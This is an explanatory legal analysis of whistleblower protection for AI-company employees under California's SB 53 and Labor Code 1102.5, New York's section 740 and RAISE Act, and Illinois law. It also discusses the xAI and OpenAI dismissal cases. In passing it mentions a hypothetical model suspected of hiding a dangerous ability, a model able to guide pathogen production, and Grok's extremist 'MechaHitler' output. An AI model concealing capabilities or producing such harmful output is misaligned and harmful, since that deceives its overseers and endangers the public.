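Suppose the company's framework says an outside firm has tested all its current models, but the company released its newest model without such a test. A salesperson finds out when a customer asks for the firm's report and the firm replies that it never received the model. A safety researcher already knows, because she would have arranged the test. Her own tests also suggest that the model could guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous pathogen.

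The company has probably made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It might invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith by arguing that the framework's writer had good reason to think the test had taken place. If that is true, the statement did not violate the act. The salesperson may still have had reasonable cause to believe it did, since she could hardly have known what the writer thought.

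She is not a covered employee, so she relies on section 1102.5. It protects her if she tells her manager, a company lawyer who has authority to investigate, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services, but not if she tells the customer, who is the one asking.

The researcher can report the false statement under either section. She can also report the model's danger under section 1107.1 if her results give her reasonable cause to believe that it poses a catastrophic risk. The salesperson cannot rely on section 1102.5 to report a danger that involves no violation of law, even if she has heard about the same results.

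Suppose the company then corrects its framework to promise outside tests for only some models, and publishes its reasons. Both employees can still report the earlier false statement. But if the company releases its next model without an outside test and says so honestly, the salesperson has no new violation to report, while the researcher can still report any danger.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
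|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they can report | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation | Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses such a danger or violation |
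| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or any employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation | A person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem |

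Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 appear to require the same belief, but section 1102.5 allows for more kinds of mistake. Section 1107.1 applies only if the company is actually a frontier developer and the employee is actually covered, and a reasonable but mistaken belief about either is not enough. If the salesperson's company turned out never to have passed the computing threshold, SB 53's duties would not have applied to it, so it could not have violated the act. She could still argue under section 1102.5, as Contreras did, that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

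SB 53 gives covered employees more protection against restrictive contracts. Section 1102.5(a), as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports and does not mention contracts. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent such reports, but only for covered employees. The salesperson would have to argue that a confidentiality agreement her company requires everyone to sign is a policy. That argument seems reasonable, but the researcher can rely on SB 53's ban instead.

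### Reports of what the company already knows

In both employees' cases, someone at the company already knows that the test never happened. Until 2023, their internal reports might have been unprotected for that reason.

The Kolla's case began in April 2014, when a bartender at a nightclub in Orange County told its owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to come back. The state's Labor Commissioner sued the club under section 1102.5 and other parts of the Labor Code. The Court of Appeal ruled that the bartender's complaint was not a "disclosure" because the owner already knew he had not paid her. In the court's view, an employee disclosed information only if it was new to the person she told, or if she believed it was.

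The Supreme Court disagreed. Liu wrote that "disclose" can also mean to bring something into the open, even if the listener already knows it. The statute protects reports to someone who can "correct" a violation as well as to someone who can "discover" one, and people can correct violations they already know about. Legislators had also used "disclose", "report" and "complain" interchangeably in drafting the law and its amendments.

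The court was also concerned that, if the law protected only reports of new information, an employee who knew that a colleague had already complained would risk her job by supporting him. Investigators would lose corroboration, and employers would find it easier to ignore a single complaint. The court held that section 1102.5 protects a report to an employer or an agency even if the recipient already knows of the violation.

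This matters at AI companies because safety staff often report to the managers who make release decisions. If a researcher tells the head of a product team that his public statement is false, the team head probably already knows. The ruling also protects employees who repeat a complaint their teammates have already made.

The ruling interprets only section 1102.5, but section 1107.1 also uses the verb "disclosing" and the same phrase about authority to investigate, discover or correct. Legislators passed SB 53 two years after the ruling and told courts to interpret the act liberally. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that "disclosing" has a narrower meaning in section 1107.1.

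### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a stricter standard for protection from retaliation than for using a large developer's anonymous channel. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith", meaning honestly, that her information indicates a danger or violation of the required kind. Section 1107.1(a) protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe this, so the facts she knows must also support her belief.

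A researcher might see one strange test result and honestly fear that the model is hiding a dangerous ability, even though she cannot reproduce the result and her colleagues think it is a measurement error. She may report it through the anonymous channel. LawAI notes that if the company then identifies and fires her, she may have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a), even though she used the channel as intended.

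Law firms do not always make this distinction. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* describes the act as protecting covered employees who report a "good-faith belief", and an employee who relied on that description would overestimate her protection.

The difference may seldom matter for reports of violations, given how much error the court allowed Contreras. It matters more for reports of danger, because early signs of danger often fall short of reasonable cause but are what a company should most want to hear about. The act requires a "reasonable internal process", and a court could narrow the gap by holding that a channel doesn't meet this requirement if the company punishes people for using it honestly, though the act does not specify this.

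If a company has its lawyers or an outside contractor run the channel, the first person to read a report may also not be on section 1107.1(a)'s list of recipients. LawAI argues that section 1102.5 fills this gap for reports of violations, because an internal process for receiving them necessarily leads to someone with authority to investigate. That argument doesn't extend to reports of dangers that break no law. A company would look bad claiming that its own channel was the wrong place to report such a danger, but an employee can't be certain that the claim would fail.

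### Using both sections in one lawsuit

Section 1107.1(j) makes the section's remedies cumulative. An employee can combine them with one another and with any other remedy or penalty under California law, so she does not have to choose one statute to sue under.

If the company fires the researcher after she reports both the false statement and the danger, she can bring claims under both sections. If the company persuades the court that she was not a covered employee, she would lose her claim under section 1107.1 but could continue with the one about the false statement under section 1102.5. If the court instead finds that she had no reasonable cause to think the statement violated the law, she could still win her claim about the danger. She could not collect the same lost pay twice.

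The clause helps a covered employee much less if she reports only a danger that breaks no law, because section 1102.5 does not apply to her. Section 1107.1 provides for attorney's fees and court orders against the employer but does not mention damages. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a National Law Review article by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, nevertheless concludes that covered employees can sue for damages.

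### What the courts have not decided

No court appears to have published a ruling on section 1107.1 in 2026, its first year in force. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* covers a former xAI engineer's lawsuit, but that case is unlikely to lead to a ruling on the section because the company fired him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

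Section 1102.5 includes wording that protects reports an employee makes as part of her job. Legislators left that wording out of section 1107.1. A company could argue that they did so deliberately, and that section 1107.1 therefore doesn't protect a safety evaluator who sends her manager alarming results, because she is only doing her job. The argument seems weak, because it would leave covered employees unprotected when they make the reports their jobs require. But a company could raise it in almost any case about an internal warning, since only covered employees can use section 1107.1.

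Section 1107.1 also lacks the language covering employees whom the employer only suspects of disclosing information. If a company receives an anonymous warning about a danger that breaks no law and fires the wrong researcher for it, a court will have to decide whether the company retaliated against her "for disclosing" information that somebody else disclosed. A court would have good reason to protect her, though the section's wording makes that harder. If a company could fire a suspect without consequences whenever it guessed wrong, everyone on a small safety team would be discouraged from reporting dangers.

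The most important open question is still how many employees count as covered. In the Kolla's case, the court relied on committee reports going back to 1984 to establish what legislators had meant. A court would have much less evidence of why legislators limited SB 53 to covered employees. Opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, indicated in an interview with the newspaper that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

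## How does an employee prove retaliation, and what can be won?

An employee whose report is protected must still prove that the company punished her for it. Companies usually give another reason for a dismissal, such as poor work, a reorganisation or a broken rule, and that reason is often at least partly true.

California law deals with this in two steps. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets them out for claims under the general whistleblower law, and section 1107.1(g) repeats them almost word for word for claims under SB 53:

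1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. It doesn't have to be the main one.
2. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported anything. California judges tell juries that this means "highly probable".

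Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a researcher's warning played some part in her dismissal, and a 65 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway because she had been missing deadlines for months. She wins, because 60 per cent is enough to show that the warning played a part, while the company must show it is "highly probable" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law does not attach a number to "highly probable", but it clearly means more than 65 per cent. An employee can therefore win even when the jury believes she would probably have lost her job anyway. This seems fair, since the company has most of the records and witnesses that could settle the question.

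If the company meets its burden, it owes the employee nothing. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a California Court of Appeal treated such proof as a complete defence under section 1102.6. Under California's employment discrimination law, by contrast, an employee can still obtain attorney's fees and a declaration that the employer discriminated.

The first step also requires some evidence that the people behind the dismissal knew or suspected that she had reported. This can be difficult if she used an anonymous channel. If the channel worked as intended, the company can plausibly claim that it did not know who had complained, and she has to explain how it found out.

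### What Lawson v. PPG changed

Although section 1102.6 dates from 2003, courts did not always apply it. JD Supra describes an older three-step test that California courts had used since about 2000. The test came from *McDonnell Douglas*, a 1973 job discrimination case in the U.S. Supreme Court. The employee first showed that she had made a protected report, that she had been harmed at work, and that the two were connected. The employer then gave a legitimate reason for the harm. Finally, the employee had to prove that this reason was a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

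Wallen Lawson's case showed how much depended on the choice of test. He worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, looking after its products in Lowe's home improvement stores. AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2022) dates the events to spring 2017. Lawson said his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice anonymously to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson's sales and evaluations had already been getting worse, and PPG fired him after he missed the goals of an improvement plan.

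A federal judge applied the older test and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson had not shown that PPG was using his poor results as a pretext. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then asked the California Supreme Court which test applied.

Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, wrote for a unanimous court that section 1102.6 governs these claims and that employees do not have to prove pretext. Courts applying the older test look for the one true reason for a dismissal, but section 1102.6 allows for several. PPG might have been unhappy with Lawson's sales and also have wanted to get rid of him for complaining. His poor sales could easily defeat his claim under the older test. Section 1102.6 requires him to provide evidence only that his complaints contributed to his dismissal, and PPG then has to prove that it would have fired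 him for his sales alone. Manatt's *California Supreme Court Sets Framework for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* quotes the court's explanation that requiring proof of pretext would go against the legislature's aim of encouraging earlier and more frequent reports.

The ruling affects settlements as well as trials. The law firm AALRR expects employers to find it exceptionally hard to defeat these claims before trial. A company facing a public trial, with its safety team's messages as evidence, has more reason to offer a good settlement. SB 53 uses the same wording and came three years after *Lawson*, so courts will very probably apply section 1107.1(g) the same way.

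### The first 90 days after a report

SB 497, a California law passed in 2023 and in force since January 2024, makes the first step easier for some employees. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law presumes that it retaliated, and the employer has to produce evidence that it did not.

SB 497 added the presumption to two parts of the Labor Code, section 98.6 and the state's equal pay law, but not to section 1102.5 itself. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for conduct described in other provisions, including the chapter that contains section 1102.5. An engineer fired a month after reporting a violation can therefore use the presumption by also suing under section 98.6.

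The presumption in section 98.6 probably doesn't help someone who reports only a danger that breaks no law. The section refers to Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, but LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that SB 53 put its whistleblower rules into a new Chapter 5.1. Legislators had no obvious reason to want this difference, and it may be an oversight. The researcher would have to persuade a jury without the presumption, but she can still use the timing of her dismissal as evidence, and the jury may find a gap of two weeks persuasive.

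SB 497 also made the civil penalty for violating section 1102.5 payable to the employee who suffered the retaliation. It did not change the two steps of section 1102.6.

### What an employee can win

Under section 1102.5, a successful employee can recover past and future lost pay and benefits, and compensation for emotional distress. At a frontier company, lost equity may be the largest item. Devin Kim, a former engineer suing xAI, claims his dismissal cost him equity compensation, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. The firm notes that employees can seek the value of forfeited equity as part of their damages. An employee would have to show how long they would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth, and both are hard to estimate at a private company whose valuation can double in a year.

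Greenberg Traurig's lawyers think covered employees can also recover damages under SB 53, although the law does not mention damages. A company could dispute this because section 1105 of the Labor Code preserves the right to damages for violations of "this chapter", which again means Chapter 5. On the other hand, section 1107.1 provides legal fees for a plaintiff who wins "a successful action", so legislators expected employees to sue, and it would be odd to create a right to sue that never led to compensation.

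A covered employee who loses her job can also avoid the problem by bringing a different claim. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California courts have let employees bring a separate tort claim when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy expressed in a statute. A court could well find such a policy in SB 53. This claim allows full damages, including punitive damages. For punitive damages, she needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which a senior person at the company must have committed or approved. The claim covers dismissals but not demotions or bad reviews. She must also show that her report was a substantial reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it was a contributing factor.

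Both whistleblower sections let a court order the company to pay a winning employee's attorney's fees, but neither lets it order a losing employee to pay the company's. This makes it easier to find a lawyer, especially for an employee who quickly found another well-paid job and so can recover little lost pay to cover a lawyer's fees.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can come within weeks, while damages come after years of litigation. Under section 1107.1(h), a covered employee can ask for a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, which is much less than she will need to prove at trial. The court must also consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

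The company cannot put the injunction on hold by appealing. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires a party to change the existing situation, such as an order to take back a dismissed employee. SB 53 removes that rule for injunctions under section 1107.1, and the general whistleblower law contains a very similar provision. This could matter most to foreign staff, who typically have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. An order that restores the job within that time could let them keep their visa, but it would come too late if it had to wait for an appeal. However, judges are often reluctant to make an employer and an employee work together again, and a company may be able to comply by paying the employee's salary while keeping them away from its models.

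### Where to bring a claim, and by when

An employee can complain to the Labor Commissioner, the head of the state agency that enforces the Labor Code, or go straight to court. The commissioner investigates at no cost to her and can order the employer to reinstate her and pay lost wages. But investigations can be slow, and the agency's staff have more experience with claims for unpaid overtime than with disputes over model evaluations.

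| Route | Time limit | What the employee must show about causation |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | One year | A contributing factor, for claims under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 |
| Lawsuit under section 1102.5 | Three years, but one year for the civil penalty | A contributing factor |
| Lawsuit under section 1107.1 | Probably three years, since SB 53 sets no limit of its own | A contributing factor |
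| Lawsuit for dismissal against public policy | Two years | A substantial reason |

An employee doesn't need to go to the commissioner before suing. But if she waits eighteen months, perhaps because she is negotiating over her shares, she will have lost both the free investigation and the civil penalty.

### Can an arbitration agreement keep the case out of court?

Many employers require staff to agree that a private arbitrator, rather than a judge and jury, will decide any dispute. Such an agreement will usually cover a claim under SB 53. The act doesn't mention arbitration, and its ban on restrictive contracts concerns agreements that prevent a protected report, which an arbitration clause doesn't do.

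California had little power to restrict arbitration agreements, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes them enforceable and overrides state laws that treat them worse than other contracts. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit relied on the Act to block a California law that barred employers from making arbitration a condition of employment.

Two rulings in November 2026 show that a lot can depend on the subject of a complaint. On 9 November, a California judge held that a former Live Nation executive had to arbitrate his claim that the company fired him for reporting corporate misconduct. *Live Nation Ex-VP Must Arbitrate $35M Whistleblower Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that the judge was worried about the arbitrator's rules on discovery, in which each side obtains the other's documents, and said the parties could bring discovery disputes to him.

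The next day, the Ninth Circuit let eight former SpaceX engineers stay in court even though all had signed arbitration agreements. SpaceX had fired them in 2022 over an open letter that criticised Elon Musk's sexual posts on Twitter. That year, Congress had passed a law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that the majority held that an employee need only assert that the conduct was sexual harassment, and that the law also covers firing someone for opposing it. Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*, also reports that the engineers did not have to "adequately allege" harassment. The dissenting judge objected that workers could now escape arbitration with "the magic words". AI safety researchers cannot avoid arbitration this way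 when they are fired for warnings about AI, because Congress has not made a similar exception for those warnings.

She does have some other ways round an agreement:

- She can argue that its terms are too unfair to enforce. Since *Armendariz* (2000), California courts have insisted that arbitration of important statutory rights include a neutral arbitrator, adequate discovery, a written decision and every remedy a court could give.
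- She can ask a court for a temporary injunction while the arbitration is pending, if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to be of use.
- She can go to the Labor Commissioner, who never signed the agreement. In 2023, a California Court of Appeal let the commissioner sue Uber over drivers who had agreed to arbitrate.

An arbitrator has to apply the same two steps, so a researcher with good evidence could still win. Arbitration does more harm to everyone else, because arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind later courts. If most frontier developers use arbitration agreements, it could be many years before a court rules on who counts as a covered employee.

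### Kim v. xAI

Kim's lawsuit is the best-documented of this kind so far. He filed it on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County, against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX. No court has tested his allegations, which are described below.

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early engineers and later led work on research tools for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. He says he repeatedly warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, lacked adequate safeguards. His complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), describes the unlawful acts he expected as ranging "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". In 2025 Grok produced extremist rants in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation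 by users. Kim says he then worked on re-evaluating the model for political bias and discrimination.

Kim blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and not Musk, who he says expected proper safety testing. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his claims that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and preferred releasing an unsafe model to a weak one. It also reports his claim that Ba tried to misrepresent figures for the Grok Code 1 model to avoid an audit that European Union rules required. In mid-September 2025, Kim was about to give company leaders a presentation on safety. He says Ba called him into his office beforehand and told him they should "go [their] separate ways".

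If these allegations are true, the first of the two steps looks fairly easy to prove. Ba knew about the complaints because Kim had made them to him, and the dismissal came just before Kim could repeat them to a larger audience. xAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed Kim anyway for another reason. Ba, who left the company in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, would be an important witness.

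It may be harder to show that the warnings were protected. SB 53 can't help Kim because it took effect after his dismissal. Section 1102.5 generally protects only reports of violations, although BAM Law describes it as covering threats to public health or safety. The passage about discrimination and weapons mentions kinds of unlawful act but no statute, and it concerns acts that xAI would commit in future. xAI could argue that predicting violations does not amount to disclosing one. Hateful output from a chatbot is also not necessarily illegal discrimination, because American law mostly forbids discrimination in particular settings such as employment and housing.

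Kim's most specific allegation concerns the European audit, but section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local law, not European law. His claim would be stronger if he could show that the same false figures might have deceived American customers or investors. Contreras's case helps him here, since Kim could have been wrong about the law and still have had reasonable cause for his belief. He has also sued for wrongful discharge, and that claim too depends on finding a public policy in existing law.

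SB 53 might have protected Kim if the events had happened a year later. LawAI counted xAI as a frontier developer, and a warning to one's supervisor about weapons of mass destruction is the sort of report that section 1107.1 describes. But Kim's job was to build research tools, so he would have had to persuade a court that his safety work made him responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, even if nobody had formally given him that responsibility. He would also have needed evidence of a specific danger, beyond a general lack of safeguards.

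Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no published answer from the companies and no ruling. If Kim signed an arbitration agreement, the first dispute may be over whether he can stay in court.

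### When there may be two reasons

Kim's account contains only one reason for his dismissal, but there are two competing reasons in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, the senior OpenAI executive who lost her job in January 2026.

Beiermeister led the team that writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal article, relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said she had told colleagues that she opposed a planned mode for erotic conversations in ChatGPT and feared it would harm users. She also thought that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were not effective enough and that it could not keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies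 the accusation, and OpenAI denies that her objections played any part.

SB 53 was in force by then, but these harms do not meet its definition of catastrophic risks. Under section 1102.5, her objection to adult mode would probably count as a disagreement over policy, because erotica for adults is generally legal. Her concern about child exploitation material is closer to a report of a violation, since federal law forbids such material and requires companies to report any they find. Her claim would also depend on whom she told and whether she thought the company was breaking the law or only doing less than it should.

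Suppose her reports were protected and she sued. There are other possible explanations besides the two accounts. Her managers might have sincerely believed the discrimination complaint and also been glad of a reason to remove an opponent of the launch. They might have dismissed her for something that would have earned an executive who supported the launch only a warning. Or the decision-makers might have had no grudge against her but relied on an investigation pushed for by someone who did. Even the people involved may not know how much each motive influenced the decision.

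A jury would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as when the male colleague complained, who investigated, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations. Several other employees and members of an advisory council on well-being also opposed adult mode. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI could argue that it does not fire people for objecting. She could reply that, as head of product policy, she was a much bigger obstacle to the launch than they were.

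The two steps determine who loses if this uncertainty remains. If the jury thought that both motives had probably played a part but could not tell whether the discrimination complaint would have been enough on its own, OpenAI would lose. Under the older test, Beiermeister would have had to show that the complaint was a pretext, and she could easily have failed if it had any merit.

Sometimes the company's stated reason for a firing concerns the disclosure itself. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, as Associated Press'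 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, and said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

As safety researchers at a large frontier developer, all three were probably covered employees. Whether section 1107.1 protects them would depend largely on what they disclosed and to whom. If an employee sends confidential test results to the Attorney General because they show a catastrophic risk, her breach of company policy is itself the protected report, so the company can't cite it as an independent reason for firing her. Section 1107.1 does not protect her if she sends the same results to a friend at another laboratory. If she does both, the company has to prove that it would have fired her for the message to her friend alone.

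## What protection do New York, Illinois and other states give?

Outside California, an employee's protection depends mostly on the general whistleblower law of the state where she works. New York and Illinois protect employees in any industry who warn of a serious danger, even if it isn't illegal. Texas gives most private-sector employees no such protection.

### New York's general whistleblower law

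Before 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protected whistleblowers only if they could prove that their employer had actually broken the law and that the violation endangered public health or safety. Dorsey & Whitney's *New Whistleblower Protections for NY Employees* (2022) explains that an amendment removed both requirements.

The current text of section 740, which FindLaw reproduces, protects an employee who reports a practice of her employer that she reasonably believes violates a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of casualties, but the danger must still be "specific". A test showing that a particular model helps with a particular weapon would probably qualify, but general unease about the pace of AI development probably would not.

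Section 740 covers all current and former employees, as well as individual contractors who employ no one, whether or not reporting is part of their duties. A contract red-teamer working for an AI company in New York could therefore use it, although SB 53 would not protect her in California. Her position would be weaker if a separate testing firm employed her, because section 740 refers to the practices of "the employer" and the danger would come from the AI company, her employer's client.

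New York employees can report to a supervisor or to a public body. Public bodies include courts, police forces, government agencies, and members of Congress and their staff, so the uncertainty about reports to Congress under SB 53 does not arise. Employees can also refuse to take part in a practice they reasonably believe is dangerous. As with SB 53, going to the press is not protected.

The definition of retaliation includes threats, reports to the immigration authorities, and actions that would harm a former employee's current or future employment. The protection for future employment is useful in a small industry where people worry about their next job. The definition also covers acts that "penalize" former employees for using their rights. A former employee who had warned a public agency about a model could argue that this stops the company from excluding her from share sales, as OpenAI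 threatened to do to a departing employee in 2024.

### Telling the employer first

Section 740 has a condition that California's laws lack. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The statute does not define how long that is. She can skip this step in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
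- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- The practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a minor's welfare.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or someone else.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it.

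The last exception will probably matter most at AI companies, where managers often see the test results before they approve a release. An employee who relies on it would want a record of the managers' decision to go ahead. The exception for imminent danger is riskier to rely on than it looks. It does not mention the employee's reasonable belief, so a company could argue that she lost her protection if the danger turned out not to be imminent. The exception for minors could help staff who worry about chatbots harming teenagers.

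The condition gives companies a chance to correct misunderstandings before a regulator gets involved, but it makes it hard for employees to stay anonymous. If an employee raises a concern with her supervisor and the state asks about the same concern a month later, the company can easily guess who reported it. She could send the supervisor an unsigned note, but she might later have to prove that she wrote it.

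An employee does not have to tell the company before giving information to a public body that is already investigating the practice.

### Suing under section 740

An employee has two years to sue and is entitled to a jury trial. She can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

However, section 740 lacks California's two-step test. The employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, and it need not prove this by clear and convincing evidence. An employee whose company had two plausible reasons for firing her would therefore usually be better off in California. A New York court can also make her pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

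### Why the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act has no whistleblower provisions.

Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had intended to include them. When he introduced the bill, he published a memo listing four things AI companies needed to do, one of which was not to fire employees who flag risks. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the bill as it stood that May. That version barred large developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the company or the state Attorney General about a "substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or injury to at least 100 people,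 or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill also required employers to post notices of these rights and allowed employees to ask a court for an injunction.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators removed this section in an amendment that came before the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated and signed in December 2025. Bores explained that his office thought the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

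He was largely right. Section 740 protects warnings about much smaller dangers than the deleted section would have, and it also covers contractors. But as Whistleblower Network News describes it, the deleted section would have let employees go to the Attorney General and mentioned no duty to tell the company first. It also would have barred employers from preventing reports, whereas section 740 forbids only retaliation and does not mention restrictive contracts.

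Hochul's changes became law on 27 March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, according to LegiPlex (2026). They bring the act close to SB 53. Like SB 53, they give employees more violations to report, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so an employee can report a missed deadline sooner.

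The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also accepts incident reports from the public. Because the office is a public body, section 740 protects an employee who reports to it, as long as she has told her employer first or an exception applies.

New York employees may not have to wait until 2027 to report this kind of violation. Section 740 defines "law" to include any "federal, state or local statute", without limiting it to New York statutes. An employee in New York whose company ignores its published framework could therefore argue that the company has violated California's SB 53, though a court might read "state" to mean only New York.

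### The Attorney General's call for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state, according to the legal news service Law360 (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*).

James's office accepts these complaints through a secure portal and treats them as confidential, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Confidential complaints aren't necessarily anonymous, because the office may know who sent one even though it does not tell the company. Confidentiality may not protect someone on a small team. If investigators ask about a test result that only three people saw, the company can infer that one of them probably complained.

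The appeal covers unsafe conduct as well as illegal conduct, but James can act only where she has legal authority. Mondaq lists the laws she cited:

- The RAISE Act lets her sue companies that break its rules, once it takes effect.
- New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect personal data.
- The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking and other unauthorised access to computers. It might be relevant to incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, though Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind.
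- Her office also has general authority to bring civil cases over violations of law.

A warning about a dangerous but lawful release does not fit easily under any of these, though it could lead investigators to a violation.

James cannot waive section 740's requirement to tell the employer first. An employee who responds to the appeal by using the portal before telling a supervisor may therefore have no protection under section 740, unless one of the five exceptions applies.

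California's SB 53 probably covers reports to California's Attorney General but not to those of other states, so a California employee who warns New York Attorney General Letitia James about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

### Illinois

Of the states compared here, Illinois has the most straightforward protection for employees who report dangers. Its Whistleblower Act, as amended effective January 2025, protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's practice violates state or federal law, or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, she can tell a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member, or go straight to a government agency.

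Illinois's good-faith standard is easier to meet than the reasonable belief that New York and California require. An evaluator honestly alarmed by a single test result she cannot reproduce has a good claim to protection in Illinois, but in New York or California she would also have to show that her fear was reasonable.

The definition of retaliation is also broad, covering any adverse action that would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting, according to the National Law Review. A researcher who kept her job and salary but lost access to the computing power she needed for her experiments could well meet this test. But the 2025 amendments, published by the Illinois General Assembly, protect employees who refuse to take part in an activity only if they believe in good faith that doing so would break the law. An employee who refuses to help with a lawful but dangerous release is therefore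 better protected in New York.

### What SB 315 adds in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Section 20 of Illinois's SB 315 copies the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the limits to covered employees and catastrophic risks. SB 315 leaves in place the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which already gives employees broader protection for warnings of danger.

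Section 20 is also hard to enforce because the act leaves it off the list of violations that carry large civil penalties and creates no private right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would still have to sue under the Whistleblower Act.

SB 315 gives employees some new rights. Frontier developers may not use contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 315's channel as an improvement on California's approach.

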